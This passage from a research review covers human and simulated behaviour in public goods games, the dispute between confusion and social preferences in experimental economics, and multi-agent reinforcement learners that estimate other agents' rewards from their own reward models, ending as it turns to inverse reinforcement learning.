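The o1 and o3-mini models, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, gave less than the others. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues link this to reasoning that focuses on each agent's own payoff. Llama's average is close to the human figure, but people punished more than they rewarded, while Llama almost only rewarded. All of these models are now old, and the open models in the two 2026 studies are small, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

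A single model's answers also vary too little. They cluster around one typical contribution, whereas a human group contains free riders, conditional cooperators and others. Teo found that raising the randomness of a model's answers only widened the cluster. Mixing models with different settings raised a measure of spread from 0.109 to 0.179, closer to the human value of 0.200.

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, based their simulated players on real ones to get varied behaviour. One language model read the records of 3,691 participants in earlier public goods games and scored each person from 0 to 10 on a list of behavioural features. Another model then played the game using profiles drawn from these records. The researchers chose the features that worked best on the earlier games and tested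 them on 250 games with new participants and new rules.

Profiles with a single well-chosen feature predicted the new results better than no profile or a general-purpose description of a person. Adding more features did not clearly help, and some features made the predictions worse than using no profile. Jäger and Reisinger's agents also differ in only one or two values, so a short description of a player may be enough. Unlike Jäger and Reisinger, Na and colleagues used data to choose the description, then tested it under rules they had not used to choose it.

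The profiles worked less well outside their own kind of game. Na and colleagues also used profiles from public goods games to simulate bargaining, and tried other pairings of games. The gains were uneven, and some profiles from other games made the predictions less accurate than using no profile. Jäger and Reisinger propose their four values as the basis for a universal model of behaviour, but have tested them in only one game.

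## People in the same position: the black-box public goods experiments

The students in Zurich knew the rules of the public goods game before they chose, while Jäger and Reisinger's agents had to learn from their outcomes. *Learning in a black box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that put people in a position much closer to that of the agents. The 236 participants made 80 decisions each. In half of these decisions, they were playing a public goods game without knowing it.

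In each round, a participant received 40 coins and could put any number of them into a virtual "black box". According to the instructions, a mathematical function with a random component would turn this input into an output, which might be larger or smaller. Participants kept the output and the coins they had held back, and exchanged them for money at the end. The box was really the common pot of a group of four, and the seemingly random component came from the other three members' contributions. The computer formed new groups every round.

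Those contributions are the hidden variable. The participant sees nothing before acting, not even the others' average, which Jäger and Reisinger's agents saw, and so can learn only the average payoff for each possible contribution.

Everyone played four games of 20 rounds. In two games the pot was multiplied by 1.6, so each coin returned 0.4 to its contributor and the best choice was to put in nothing. In the other two it was multiplied by 6.4, so each coin returned 1.6 and the best choice was to put in everything. In all four games, the best choice didn't depend on what the other players did.

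Nax and colleagues compared three levels of information. In the black-box version, participants saw only their own contribution and payoff. In the standard version, they knew the rules and saw their group's contributions after each round. In the enhanced version, they also saw the others' payoffs. Each person played two black-box games and two games of one of the other versions. The main results come from the 4,960 black-box decisions of people who had not yet played either of the other versions.

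### How people search

Several theories describe learners who react only to their own payoffs. In near-far search, a model of how bees forage, a bee stays among nearby flowers while the nectar lasts and flies far away when the nectar runs low. Under "win-stay, lose-shift", a learner keeps a choice until its payoff drops, then picks a new one at random. Under "probe-and-adjust", a learner occasionally tries something different and goes back if the payoff is no better. Theorists have shown that simple rules like these can lead players in many games to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

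Nax and colleagues derived five patterns from these theories and explain them with an example. A player puts in 10 coins in each of the first two rounds and $x$ coins in the third. If the payoff fell from the first round to the second, the player should be less likely to choose $x = 10$, and the values of $x$ should vary more and lie further from 10.

The other two patterns concern what comes next. Suppose the player changed to some $x$ other than 10. If the payoff then fell, the player should be more likely to return to 10. If it held steady or rose, the player should be more inclined to continue in the same direction. All five patterns appeared in the black box:

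| Behaviour | After a fall in payoff | After a steady or higher payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the same contribution | 23% | 33% |
| Standard deviation of changes, in coins | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| Average size of a change, in coins | 11.4 | 9.2 |
| Returning to the earlier contribution | 21% | 8% |
| Average next change after an increase | −6.5 | −1.6 |
| Average next change after a decrease | +5.5 | +2.5 |

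A fall in payoff reduced how often people kept the same contribution by 12 per cent, give or take 2, after controlling for differences between people, sessions and rounds. The evidence on the direction of changes is weaker than the name "directional bias" suggests. People who had raised their contribution tended to lower it next time even after a successful increase, though by less than after an unsuccessful one. One likely reason is that someone who has just raised their contribution has more room to lower it than to raise it further.

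The example also shows why these rules can mislead a learner. The player put in 10 coins in both of the first two rounds, so any change in payoff came from the other players and didn't show whether 10 was a good choice. Yet people who had kept their contribution the same were 13 per cent (± 4) more likely to try something else after a fall in payoff than after a rise. A regression on all of a player's experiences would average these changes in payoff out.

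The patterns mostly held among people who knew the rules, although after a decrease the directional effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Contributions fell towards zero in all versions of the low-return game. In the high-return game, only some people learned to contribute everything. Nax and colleagues suggest that larger swings in payoffs may have slowed learning there, and a short calculation supports this.

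### How much a payoff reveals

Let $m$ be the marginal per capita return, $N$ the group size and $E$ the coins a player starts with. A player who contributes $c$ while the others contribute $c_j$ earns

$$\pi = E - (1-m)\,c + m\sum_{j} c_j$$

The middle term is the effect the player needs to learn, and the sum is noise from the player's point of view. If everyone chooses at random and independently, with variance $\sigma^2$, the covariance between contribution and payoff is $-(1-m)\sigma^2$. The variance of the payoff is $(1-m)^2\sigma^2 + m^2(N-1)\sigma^2$, because the variances of independent choices add up. The correlation is therefore

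$$r = \frac{-(1-m)}{\sqrt{(1-m)^2 + m^2(N-1)}}$$

A regression of payoff on contribution over $n$ rounds gives a slope about $|r|\sqrt{n-2}/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ standard errors from zero. Setting this to 2, a common threshold for detecting an effect, gives

$$n = 2 + \frac{4m^2(N-1)}{(1-m)^2}$$

In the low-return game of Nax and colleagues, the correlation between a player's contribution and own payoff is −0.65, and a learner needs about 7 rounds. In the high-return game, the correlation is only +0.21, and a learner needs about 87 rounds. Each game lasted 20 rounds, which is long enough to learn only the low-return game. Contributing a coin changes the player's own payoff by 0.6 in both games, but the noise from the other players is four times as large in the high-return game.

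Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, tested the effect of difficulty directly. They gave 216 people 20 coins per round for 16 rounds and varied the group size and the return. Their own measure of difficulty is "influence", the share of a player's possible range of payoffs that the player controls:

$$i = \frac{1-m}{(1-m) + m(N-1)}$$

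The two measures agree on the easiest box but not on the other two:

| Group size and return | Influence | Correlation | Rounds a regression needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, 0.4 | 43% | −0.73 | 6 |
| 12 players, 0.4 | 12% | −0.41 | 22 |
| 3 players, 0.8 | 11% | −0.17 | 130 |

The large group looks almost as hard as the high return when measured by influence, because influence counts the full range from eleven people contributing nothing to eleven contributing everything. When people choose independently, high and low contributions partly cancel out, so the total rarely comes near either extreme. Measured by the correlation, the large group needs only about a sixth as many rounds.

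### What the players learned

In the easy box, contributions fell from 46 per cent of the coins to 15 per cent. In both difficult boxes, they ended at about half, which is also what people would contribute on average if they chose at random.

These participants learned in groups, so each person's learning changed the payoffs the others learned from. Burton-Chellew and West (2022), in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, removed this complication by replacing the hidden people with computer players that chose a random number of coins between 0 and 20. They recruited 222 new participants and extended some games to 40 rounds. After the game, they asked participants whether there was a best number of coins to put in and, if so, what it was; the right answer was always 0.

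| Average number of coins, out of 20 | 3 players, 0.4 | 12 players, 0.4 | 3 players, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final contribution, hidden people, 16 rounds | 3.0 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| Final contribution, computers, 16 rounds | 4.7 | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| Final contribution, computers, 40 rounds | not tested | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Stated best number, hidden people, 16 rounds | 1.5 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| Stated best number, computers, 16 rounds | 3.0 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
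| Stated best number, computers, 40 rounds | not tested | 4.0 | 3.5 |

None of the differences between hidden people and computers was statistically significant. People can therefore learn the game even if nobody around them is learning. The longer games show that people can also learn in the difficult boxes, but slowly. The stated beliefs need some caution because they include only people who thought there was a best number, which was 24 of 46 participants after the long game with the high return.

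It should have been much easier to learn that contributing loses money in the large group than with the high return, but people did about equally badly in both. Suppose a learner plays at random for 16 rounds, fits a straight line to the results and then acts on the slope, however uncertain the estimate. The learner would reach the correct conclusion about 96 per cent of the time in the large group and 75 per cent of the time with the high return. Average contributions would then be about 1 coin in the large group and 5 with the high return, whereas the participants still contributed about 10 in both.

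The search patterns suggest a reason, since someone who compares only the latest two rounds ignores most of the data. If everyone plays at random, a player who lowers their contribution sees their payoff rise about 76 per cent of the time in the easy box, 64 per cent in the large group and 56 per cent with the high return. Someone who reacts to each change will therefore often draw the wrong conclusion in both difficult boxes, even though a regression on 16 rounds from the large group can find the right direction.

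With the high return, contributions fell within 40 rounds, although a regression needs about 130 to pass the threshold. This can happen because the average falls as soon as more people lean towards the right answer than the wrong one, even if nobody is sure. Players can also learn faster by choosing more informative actions. Switching between 0 and 20 coins, instead of choosing evenly from the whole range, would cut the number of rounds needed from 130 to about 49, and from 22 to about 9 in the large group.

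### Confusion or generosity

In ordinary public goods games, where people know the rules, contributions also tend to start at about half and then decline. Fischbacher and colleagues proposed one explanation, that many people are conditional cooperators who give less when others disappoint them. Burton-Chellew and West instead argue that most people are "confused learners" who want to earn money, misunderstand how, and gradually discover that contributing costs them money.

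The two explanations imply different utility functions. If people are conditional cooperators, a contribution is evidence that they care about other people's payoffs or about fairness. If they are confused, the same contribution reveals a mistaken belief about how to increase their own payoff.

The black-box experiments show that learning alone can produce the familiar decline in contributions. In an earlier experiment that Burton-Chellew and West describe, contributions fell from between 40 and 50 per cent to about 15 per cent over 16 rounds, both in the black box and in the ordinary game. But similar averages can have different causes. Someone who knows nothing about the box may start near the middle because it seems a reasonable guess, while someone who knows the rules may start there because they want to share.

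Burton-Chellew and West compared 237 published games with 17,940 participants. On average, contributions started at 49 per cent and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. They fell faster when players had more influence over their own payoffs, as expected if players were learning. None of the explanations based on altruism that the researchers tested fitted the data as well.

However, influence can also measure how much it costs a player to help the others. Contributing one coin costs the player $1-m$ and gives the others $m(N-1)$ in total, so influence equals the cost to the giver divided by the sum of the cost and the benefit to others. An altruist who weighs cost against benefit might also stop contributing sooner when influence is high. Burton-Chellew and West tested the total benefit to others, but not this ratio.

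Two of their other results are harder to explain by altruism. First, the correlation between contribution and payoff, which they estimated by simulation, predicted the decline better than influence did. This makes sense if players were learning, but an altruist has no obvious reason to care about that correlation. Second, influence had no significant effect in the 27 games in which players saw everyone's payoffs in their group. Those players could see that people who contributed less earned more, so they didn't have to infer it from their own noisy results.

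Burton-Chellew and West also examined ten games in which contributing everything was best for both the player and the group. On average, people started by contributing only 66 per cent. Someone who understood the game and wanted to help would have contributed everything, though spite could also explain contributing less.

### Separating payoffs from social information

*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) tested the two explanations with 616 participants in Switzerland. Everyone received the full rules and played nine rounds in a fixed group of four with a return of 0.4. The treatments differed only in what participants saw after each round.

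| Feedback | Groups | Decline per round, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 1.0 |
| Other players' contributions | 53 | 1.9 |
| Own payoff | 40 | 3.6 |
| Both | 40 | 3.4 |

Seeing the others' contributions made no significant difference to how fast contributions declined compared with seeing nothing, although conditional cooperators need this information to react. Showing payoffs as well nearly doubled the rate of decline, even though anyone who knew the rules could have calculated them. Nine rounds are also enough to learn from payoffs here, since a regression needs about seven.

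This is strong evidence that payoffs drive much of the decline, but weaker evidence that people misunderstood the game at the start, because a person might know that contributing costs money but focus more on the cost when they see their earnings on the screen.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin also tested understanding more directly. Before the main game, participants played one round with computers, knowing that no other person would benefit from their contributions, yet 82 per cent contributed something and the average contribution was 41 per cent of their money. After the main game, only 25 per cent correctly answered that a player trying to earn the most in a single round need not consider what the others contribute. When asked about their motives, 54 per cent chose making as much money as possible for themselves, 28 per cent chose avoiding unequal outcomes and 12 per cent chose helping the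 group.

About half of the participants thought that the most profitable contribution depended on what the others did. This is close to the share of conditional cooperators in Zurich, and Burton-Chellew and Guérin suggest that such "types" may be different levels of understanding. If so, Jäger and Reisinger reproduced a widespread mistake in their conforming agents by modelling it as a preference.

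### The case for social preferences

*Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct recent challenge to the confusion explanation. Wang and colleagues gave participants more training to reduce confusion, then compared games with people and games with computers. Participants contributed significantly more when they played with people, and the mix of behavioural types differed. Wang and colleagues conclude that social preferences play a crucial role, and suggest that people who give to computers may be following a social norm rather than making a mistake.

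Their measure of confusion is open to dispute. Participants had to complete a quiz correctly before continuing, and afterwards only 2.5 per cent in one experiment and 4 per cent in the other misunderstood the game. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74 per cent of participants in the second experiment failed another question that was very similar to the one in the Swiss study.

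The two questions test different things. Wang and colleagues asked for the most profitable contribution when the others had put in 30 units in total. The other question asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what the others put in. Someone can work out that the answer to the first is zero without realising that it is zero whatever the others put in. Strømland and colleagues add that some people may think their own choice can influence the others' choices in the same round.

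In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) also point out that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with less training, and so could not show that training reduced confusion. Participants also still gave substantial amounts to computers. Wang and colleagues' position, as summed up in the title of their *Reply to Strømland et al*, is that researchers should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

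Other experiments also support social preferences. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some players which strategy would maximise their income. This advice should have reduced contributions if confusion were the main reason for giving, but it made no significant difference. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012), in *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, limited what players knew, much as the black-box experiments do, but reached a different conclusion. They found that simple learning could not produce the changes in contributions that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators.

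### How much of each

Many researchers think both explanations are partly right. In *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) compared an ordinary game with one in which each person knowingly played with computers. They treated giving to computers as confusion and any additional giving to people as social motivation, and attributed about half of cooperation to confusion.

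The same subtraction gives a much higher figure for the Swiss participants. They gave 41 per cent to computers and then about 48 per cent in their first round with people, so confusion would account for roughly 85 per cent of what they first gave to people. But they always played with the computers first, and the method counts as confusion any habit of sharing that carries over to computers. If Wang and colleagues are right about social norms, both estimates are too high.

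The black box avoids this problem, because participants who see no social situation have no reason to apply a norm of sharing. When people in the 2021 experiment were asked what the study was about, at most 5 of 216 mentioned anything social, while 57 per cent said it was about risk, gambling or investing. But the black box also hides the rules, so it shows how completely uninformed people behave and can't tell us how many players in an ordinary game are confused.

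Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite Wang and colleagues' challenge and regard the dispute as unresolved. The evidence best fits a mixture of confusion and social preferences. Confusion alone doesn't explain why trained participants gave more to people than to computers, and social preferences alone don't explain why redundant information about payoffs made contributions fall faster. Anyone inferring a utility function from contributions therefore also needs to know what the players believed about the game, or they may mistake a misunderstanding for generosity.

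## Agents whose objective depends on rewards they cannot see

The objectives of Jäger and Reisinger's agents depended on the other players' payoffs, but the program calculated each objective's value and gave it to the agent. Agents outside a simulation aren't given this value. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), agents know how their objective depends on other agents' rewards but observe only their own rewards. Each agent estimates the others' rewards by calculating what it would have received in their place.

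A *reward* here is the number the game gives an agent, such as 1 for eating an apple. The agent's utility is its own reward plus a *social term*, which depends on how well the other agents are doing.

### Inequity-averse learners

The best-known social term comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. An agent with reward $r_i$ in a group of $N$ has the utility

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\,0)$$

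The weight $\alpha$ penalises the agent for earning less than others, and $\beta$ penalises it for earning more. These are simple models of envy and guilt, respectively.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave this utility to groups of five learners in Cleanup and Harvest, the two apple games described earlier. Rewards in these games arrive at different times, so the agents compared running sums in which old rewards fade. In Cleanup, guilt led groups to settle on having two agents regularly clean the water. In Harvest, an agent could give up 1 unit of reward to fine another agent 50, and a single envious agent could stop the group from stripping the trees, although the fines wasted much of what the group gained.

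Hughes and colleagues let every agent observe everyone's running sum of rewards at every step. Many later methods, including the mixture of altruism and fairness in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), also rely on other agents' rewards.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

Mohamed and colleagues withhold the others' rewards but let each agent see the others' *transitions* during training. A transition consists of what an agent observed, what it did and what it observed next. The method has four steps:

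1. Agent $i$ fits a neural network $f_i$ to its own transitions, using squared error, to predict its own reward.
2. It applies the same network to agent $j$'s transitions, which gives the estimate $\hat r_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o'_j)$.
3. It keeps a running sum of these estimates for every other agent.
4. It puts the sums into the social term in place of the true ones.

This works because the games reward every agent for the same events, and each observation shows the game from its own agent's position. Eating an apple therefore looks much the same in $j$'s data as in $i$'s. The method also doesn't require $j$ to act sensibly, because $i$ evaluates what happened to $j$ rather than what $j$ was trying to do.

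The network can only recognise rewards that its training data contain. An agent that settles into cleaning stops eating apples, so its recent data no longer include any apple rewards. The network may then lose the ability to recognise them and predict no reward for an agent that is eating. This resembles the problem of unreached states in Sugarscape, except that the agent once had the missing data.

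Each agent therefore stores up to 2,048 of its own transitions with a non-zero reward and trains on a sample of them alongside its latest data. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016) used a similar remedy, drawing equally from rewarding and non-rewarding experiences. The social term also stays off for the first 20,000 steps, while the network learns.

Replay can supply only rewards that the agent has already encountered. It could also distort the estimates if the same transition sometimes gave a reward of 10 and sometimes 0, because the store would keep only the 10s. If that transition were equally common in both samples, the estimate would rise from 5 to 7.5. The risk is small in these games, where the transition normally determines the reward.

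### Changing the reward or the policy update

The agents learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a policy to choose actions and a critic to predict future rewards. After each action, the program calculates how much better or worse the result was than the critic predicted. It makes the action more likely if the result was better and less likely if it was worse.

The estimates can enter this process in two places. In the first version, the agent adds the social term to its reward, so the critic also learns to predict it. In the second, the reward and the critic stay as they are, and the agent calculates a score for each of the others:

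$$\hat\delta_{ij} = \hat r_{ij} + \gamma V_i(o'_j) - V_i(o_j)$$

Here $V_i$ is agent $i$'s own critic. The program accumulates these scores over the following steps and uses them to adjust how strongly it reinforces $i$'s action. If $i$ pulls a lever and $j$ then leaves through the open door, $j$'s score is high and $i$ becomes more likely to pull the lever again.

Mohamed and colleagues point out that the second version does not maximise any fixed objective. There might therefore be no utility function to recover from such an agent's behaviour.

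A running sum also counts only what an agent has already earned. An agent that has just cleaned the river may have a low sum, even though apples will soon grow for it. The *look-ahead* corrects this by adding the value that $i$'s own critic assigns to the other agent's new position, which is what $i$ would expect to gain from being there.

### Results in three games

Escape Room, from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), has the simplest rules. Five agents each choose to stay, pull a lever or go to a door. Pulling the lever costs 1. If at least three agents pull it together, the door opens and everyone at the door receives 10. The best possible total is $2 \times 10 - 3 = 17$, with three agents at the lever and two at the door. Clean Up also had five agents, and Commons Harvest had seven.

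Mohamed and colleagues tuned the settings on three runs of each game, then trained every learner from scratch in eight new runs. The table compares independent learners, which have no social term, with two kinds of social agent. Benevolent agents gain when the others' average reward rises, and inequity-averse agents are penalized for gaps between rewards. The benevolent agents that estimate the others' rewards use those estimates in the policy update, while the inequity-averse ones use them in the reward, together with the look-ahead. Each cell gives the group's total return, then the return of its worst-off agent.

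| Learner | Escape Room | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | −0.3 / −0.3 | 248 / 5 | 211 / 28 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17 / −1 | 1,530 / 0 | 657 / 1 |
| Benevolent, estimates | 15.7 / −1 | 1,286 / 83 | 416 / 9 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17 / −1 | 964 / 96 | −1,935 / −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates | 17 / −1 | 1,353 / 252 | 271 / 0 |

In Escape Room, independent learners never learn to open the door because pulling the lever only benefits other agents. An agent with a social term in its objective can recognise that benefit if it has been through the open door. However, inequity-averse agents earned no reward when they used their estimates of others' rewards in the policy update, because being ahead changed how they weighted the scores but never reduced their own reward.

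In Clean Up, the benevolent agents with true rewards produced the most, but they split into eaters and cleaners. The two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards produced about 12 per cent less but shared the apples and the work almost equally.

These agents also outproduced inequity-averse agents with true rewards, which is surprising because they had less information. Mohamed and colleagues think that true rewards make an agent that has just eaten an apple seem too far ahead of one that is cleaning. When the penalty for being ahead was strong, agents with true rewards stopped eating, so tuning selected a weak penalty.

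But only the agents with estimates had the look-ahead, which roughly doubled their total. Without it, they would have produced less than the agents with true rewards. Results for other group sizes are mixed. With three agents, the total was 820 with true rewards and 664 with estimates and the look-ahead. With seven, it was 345 with true rewards and 1,069 with estimates, even without the look-ahead. The estimates are clearly good enough to support cooperation in Clean Up, but there is much less evidence that they work better than true rewards.

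### Taking turns at the lever

In every successful Escape Room group, the same two agents left through the door each time and the other three took the penalty for pulling the lever, an unfair split that the totals don't show. No single episode can be fair, because someone has to pull the lever, but the agents could take turns across episodes.

Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave each agent a ledger, a running average of what it and each of the others had earned per episode, with estimates for the others. If an agent has been ahead, the ledger reduces its gains:

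$$r_i - \kappa A_i \max(r_i, 0), \qquad A_i = \frac{a_i}{a_i + c_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is agent $i$'s average lead over the other agents, counting zero for any agent that is not behind it. The scale $c_i$ is the size of agent $i$'s average return plus the average size of the others' average returns, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the reduction.

Suppose two agents average 10 and three average −1. For each agent averaging 10, $a_i = 8.25$ and $c_i = 13.25$, so $A_i$ is 0.38. A reward of 10 then shrinks to 6.2 with $\kappa = 1$ and becomes a loss of about 5 with $\kappa = 4$. The ledger takes effect only once some agent earns a reasonable amount, because using it from the beginning stopped cooperation from forming.

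With the ledger, inequity-averse agents shared the lever in all eight runs. The worst-off agent gained 1.3 per episode instead of losing 1, but the group's total fell from 17 to 13.1. The agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever at the first step about 35 per cent of the time. If five agents decide independently at that rate, exactly three pull it with probability $10 \times 0.35^3 \times 0.65^2 = 0.18$, which matches the observed rate. In tests with benevolent agents, replacing the private ledgers with a single shared ledger of true returns barely changed the total, so better estimates would not have solved this problem.

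### Why Commons Harvest is the exception

Commons Harvest is the only game of the three where agents with true rewards produced far more than any agents with estimates. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this to poor estimates. In the other games, each agent used a separate network to predict rewards. In Commons Harvest, that network was too slow to train on the large images, so the researchers used a small one that relied on image features from the policy. The policy had learned those features for choosing actions, not for recognising rewards.

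The beam made this worse. An apple gives a reward of 1, while being hit gives −50. Under squared error, failing to predict one hit adds as much to the loss as failing to predict 2,500 apples, so training strongly pushes the network to predict hits accurately but does very little to improve its predictions about apples. Yet an agent needs to recognise apples if it is to leave some for others. The researchers have not tested whether a better reward model would close the gap.

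Most of the group did not benefit from the additional production with true rewards. Among benevolent agents with true rewards, one took about 560 of the 657 points. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards ended up firing at one another and averaged −1,935 points, though their scores varied enormously between runs.

Even an equal result is hard to interpret in this game. Mohamed and colleagues included a control whose agents rescaled their own rewards and ignored everyone else. It reached a total of 302 and left its worst-off agent with 31, more than any of the social learners in the table. The benevolent agents with estimates learned restraint, since they doubled the independent learners' total and ate their apples about four times later on average. However, they shared the gains less equally than the control.

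### Seeing less, and wanting different things

In the main experiments, every agent saw the whole map. In a second set, each saw only a 15-by-15-cell window around itself, so $i$ had to judge $j$ from a part of the map that $i$ might never have seen from that position.

Benevolent agents that used estimated rewards in the policy update performed well without the full view. In Clean Up, they produced about 1,280, as they had with the full view, and 1,725 with memory. Benevolent agents that used true rewards produced more, about 1,900 without memory and 2,196 with it, but their poorest agent again ended up with nothing.

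In Clean Up without memory, inequity-averse agents that used reward estimates and the look-ahead earned nothing. Their estimates were accurate, with a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. The look-ahead caused the failure. The critic misjudged positions it saw through another agent's window, so the agents reacted to inequality that did not exist. Agents with true rewards also earned nothing with the look-ahead, but earned 573 without it.

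Another experiment broke the assumption that everyone has the same reward function. Two of the five agents in Clean Up received a reward of 2 per apple instead of 1. Suppose one of them and an ordinary agent each eat 100 apples. Their true rewards are 200 and 100, but the ordinary agent counts 100 for both and the higher-reward agent counts 200 for both, so each sees their rewards as equal.

The poorest member still did better in groups that estimated rewards than in groups that saw the true ones (101 versus 1 among benevolent agents, and 224 versus 117 among inequity-averse ones). But no group divided the apples according to how much each agent valued them, so the experiment can't show whether an agent that tried to account for others' tastes would be misled by assuming they match its own.

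Seeing true rewards can also mislead agents. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) gave half the agents in Harvest a reward of 0.5 per apple and the other half 1.5. The inequity-averse agents with low rewards suffered such large penalties for falling behind that they stopped moving. Under a different fairness rule, they targeted the agents with higher rewards when firing, because this narrowed the gap. Demir and colleagues improved cooperation with several changes, including comparing how well each agent was doing within its own range of rewards. An agent that judges everyone by its own rewards would avoid part of this problem by accident, because it doesn't see the difference in rewards.

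### When an average hides a gap

Mohamed and colleagues note that error can also arise because the reward model predicts averages, and a social term calculated from an average can differ from the average of the social term.

Suppose agent $i$ receives 5 and agent $j$ receives 0 or 10 with equal chance. Agent $j$ is then equally likely to be 5 ahead or 5 behind, so the expected gap is 2.5 in each direction. If $i$ can't tell from $j$'s transition which reward $j$ received, its network predicts 5. This equals $i$'s own reward, so both penalties are zero.

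The same thing happens whenever $j$'s possible rewards lie on both sides of $i$'s. Averaging $j$'s rewards cancels cases in which $j$ is ahead against cases in which $j$ is behind, so even an exact mean can understate the penalty, but never overstate it. If $i$ received 12 instead, $j$ would always be behind, and the average gap would be 7, the same as the gap between $i$'s reward and $j$'s mean reward.

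A benevolent agent avoids this error because its social term only adds rewards. *AETDICE* (2026), a study of learning with several objectives, states the general rule that a linear utility gives the same result whether one applies it before or after averaging, but a nonlinear one may not.

Whether the zero penalty is wrong also depends on what the agent is supposed to care about. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the utility of an average result from the average utility of individual results. A company that processes thousands of videos may care about average performance, while a patient treated once cares about that one result. If $i$ objects only to long-run inequality, two agents that both average 5 are equal, so the penalty should be zero.

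The running sums lie between these two cases. Over 100 independent rounds, $j$'s total would typically differ from 500 by about 50, so the expected gap would be about 20 in each direction, or 0.2 per round instead of 2.5. Sums that fade quickly average over fewer rounds, so more of the error remains.

An agent that cares about individual results could predict the probability of each reward instead of the mean. It would apply the formula to 0 and to 10 separately and then average the results, which gives the correct 2.5. *Bayesian Optimization of Composite Functions* (Astudillo and Frazier, 2019) uses the same order of operations for expensive experiments. Its method models the unknown parts of a score, then derives the distribution of the score from that model.

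### Learning the parts or the total

Jäger and Reisinger's agents avoid this error because the program applies the formula before the network takes the average. In the earlier example, with both penalties at full weight in a group of two, the gap is 5 whether $j$ receives 0 or 10, so $i$'s utility is always $5 - 5 = 0$. A network trained on that total correctly predicts 0, whereas an agent that learns the mean rewards and then applies the formula predicts 5.

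However, the program can calculate that total only if it knows $j$'s reward. Learning the total keeps the others' rewards hidden from the agent, but not from whoever sends it the outcome. An agent that knows the formula does not need anyone to send it the outcome.

If its concern for fairness changes, an agent that knows the formula can also keep its reward model and change one weight, whereas a network trained on the total has to learn from new outcomes. The reward model remains valid even when the others change their behaviour, which makes averages of the total out of date, because it estimates rewards from the actions the agent observes.

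In *Investigating Composite Modeling in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Design*, Ye, Goli and colleagues (2026) examined when it helps to measure the parts of a score as well as the total. They proved that the parts add no information if each total can come from only one combination of part values. The same is true if the total is a weighted sum of the parts and the statistical model meets an extra condition. A gap penalty fits neither case, since a penalty of 5 could mean that the agent is 5 ahead or 5 behind.

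In a test where the score was the square of a hidden quantity, learning that quantity reduced the final gap to the best possible score by 99.8 per cent. Learning it brought no significant gain when the score was the quantity itself. In realistic design problems with several objectives, the average gains were at most 14 per cent, and two problems hardly benefited even though their formulas were suitable. The learner in these tests measured the parts of the score directly, whereas Mohamed and colleagues' agents have to estimate them.

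Their method also assumes that someone has already written down the right social term. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) instead train a network to decide how much to reward agents for each action in the Harvest game. The network learns from an outside program that judges whole episodes by a measure such as equality or total reward. In one version, the network learned to give less for eating an isolated apple, although nobody had told it how apples grow back. But a judgement on a whole episode gives little information about which action deserves the credit, and Caftory and colleagues do not claim that the network divides the credit correctly or that only one correct division exists.

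Self-reference gives much more detailed feedback, but only about rewards that the agent knows from its own experience. If $j$ valued clean water for its own sake, $i$'s model could not represent this. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an agent could use its own reward model as a first guess and correct it by watching what the others choose.

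## Inverse reinforcement learning: recovering a utility from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent values from what it chooses. The analyst, a person or a program, observes the situations the agent faced and the actions it took, but none of its outcomes. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem as finding a reward function (the field's name for a utility function) that makes the observed behaviour optimal, given a model of how actions change the situation.

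In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) give two reasons for recovering a utility function from behaviour. The function could help explain how people and animals learn, and it could give a machine a goal that nobody knows how to write down. It may also apply in situations nobody demonstrated. In the largest published application they know of, researchers fitted a function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved route recommendations by 16 to 24 per cent.

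### From choices to values

If people always took the best action, their choices would reveal only an order. Someone who always picks A over B might value it slightly more or a hundred times more. Real choices vary, and the variation carries information about the size of the difference. Most methods assume the softmax rule, in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \frac{\exp(Q(o,a)/\tau)}{\sum_{b} \exp(Q(o,b)/\tau)}$$

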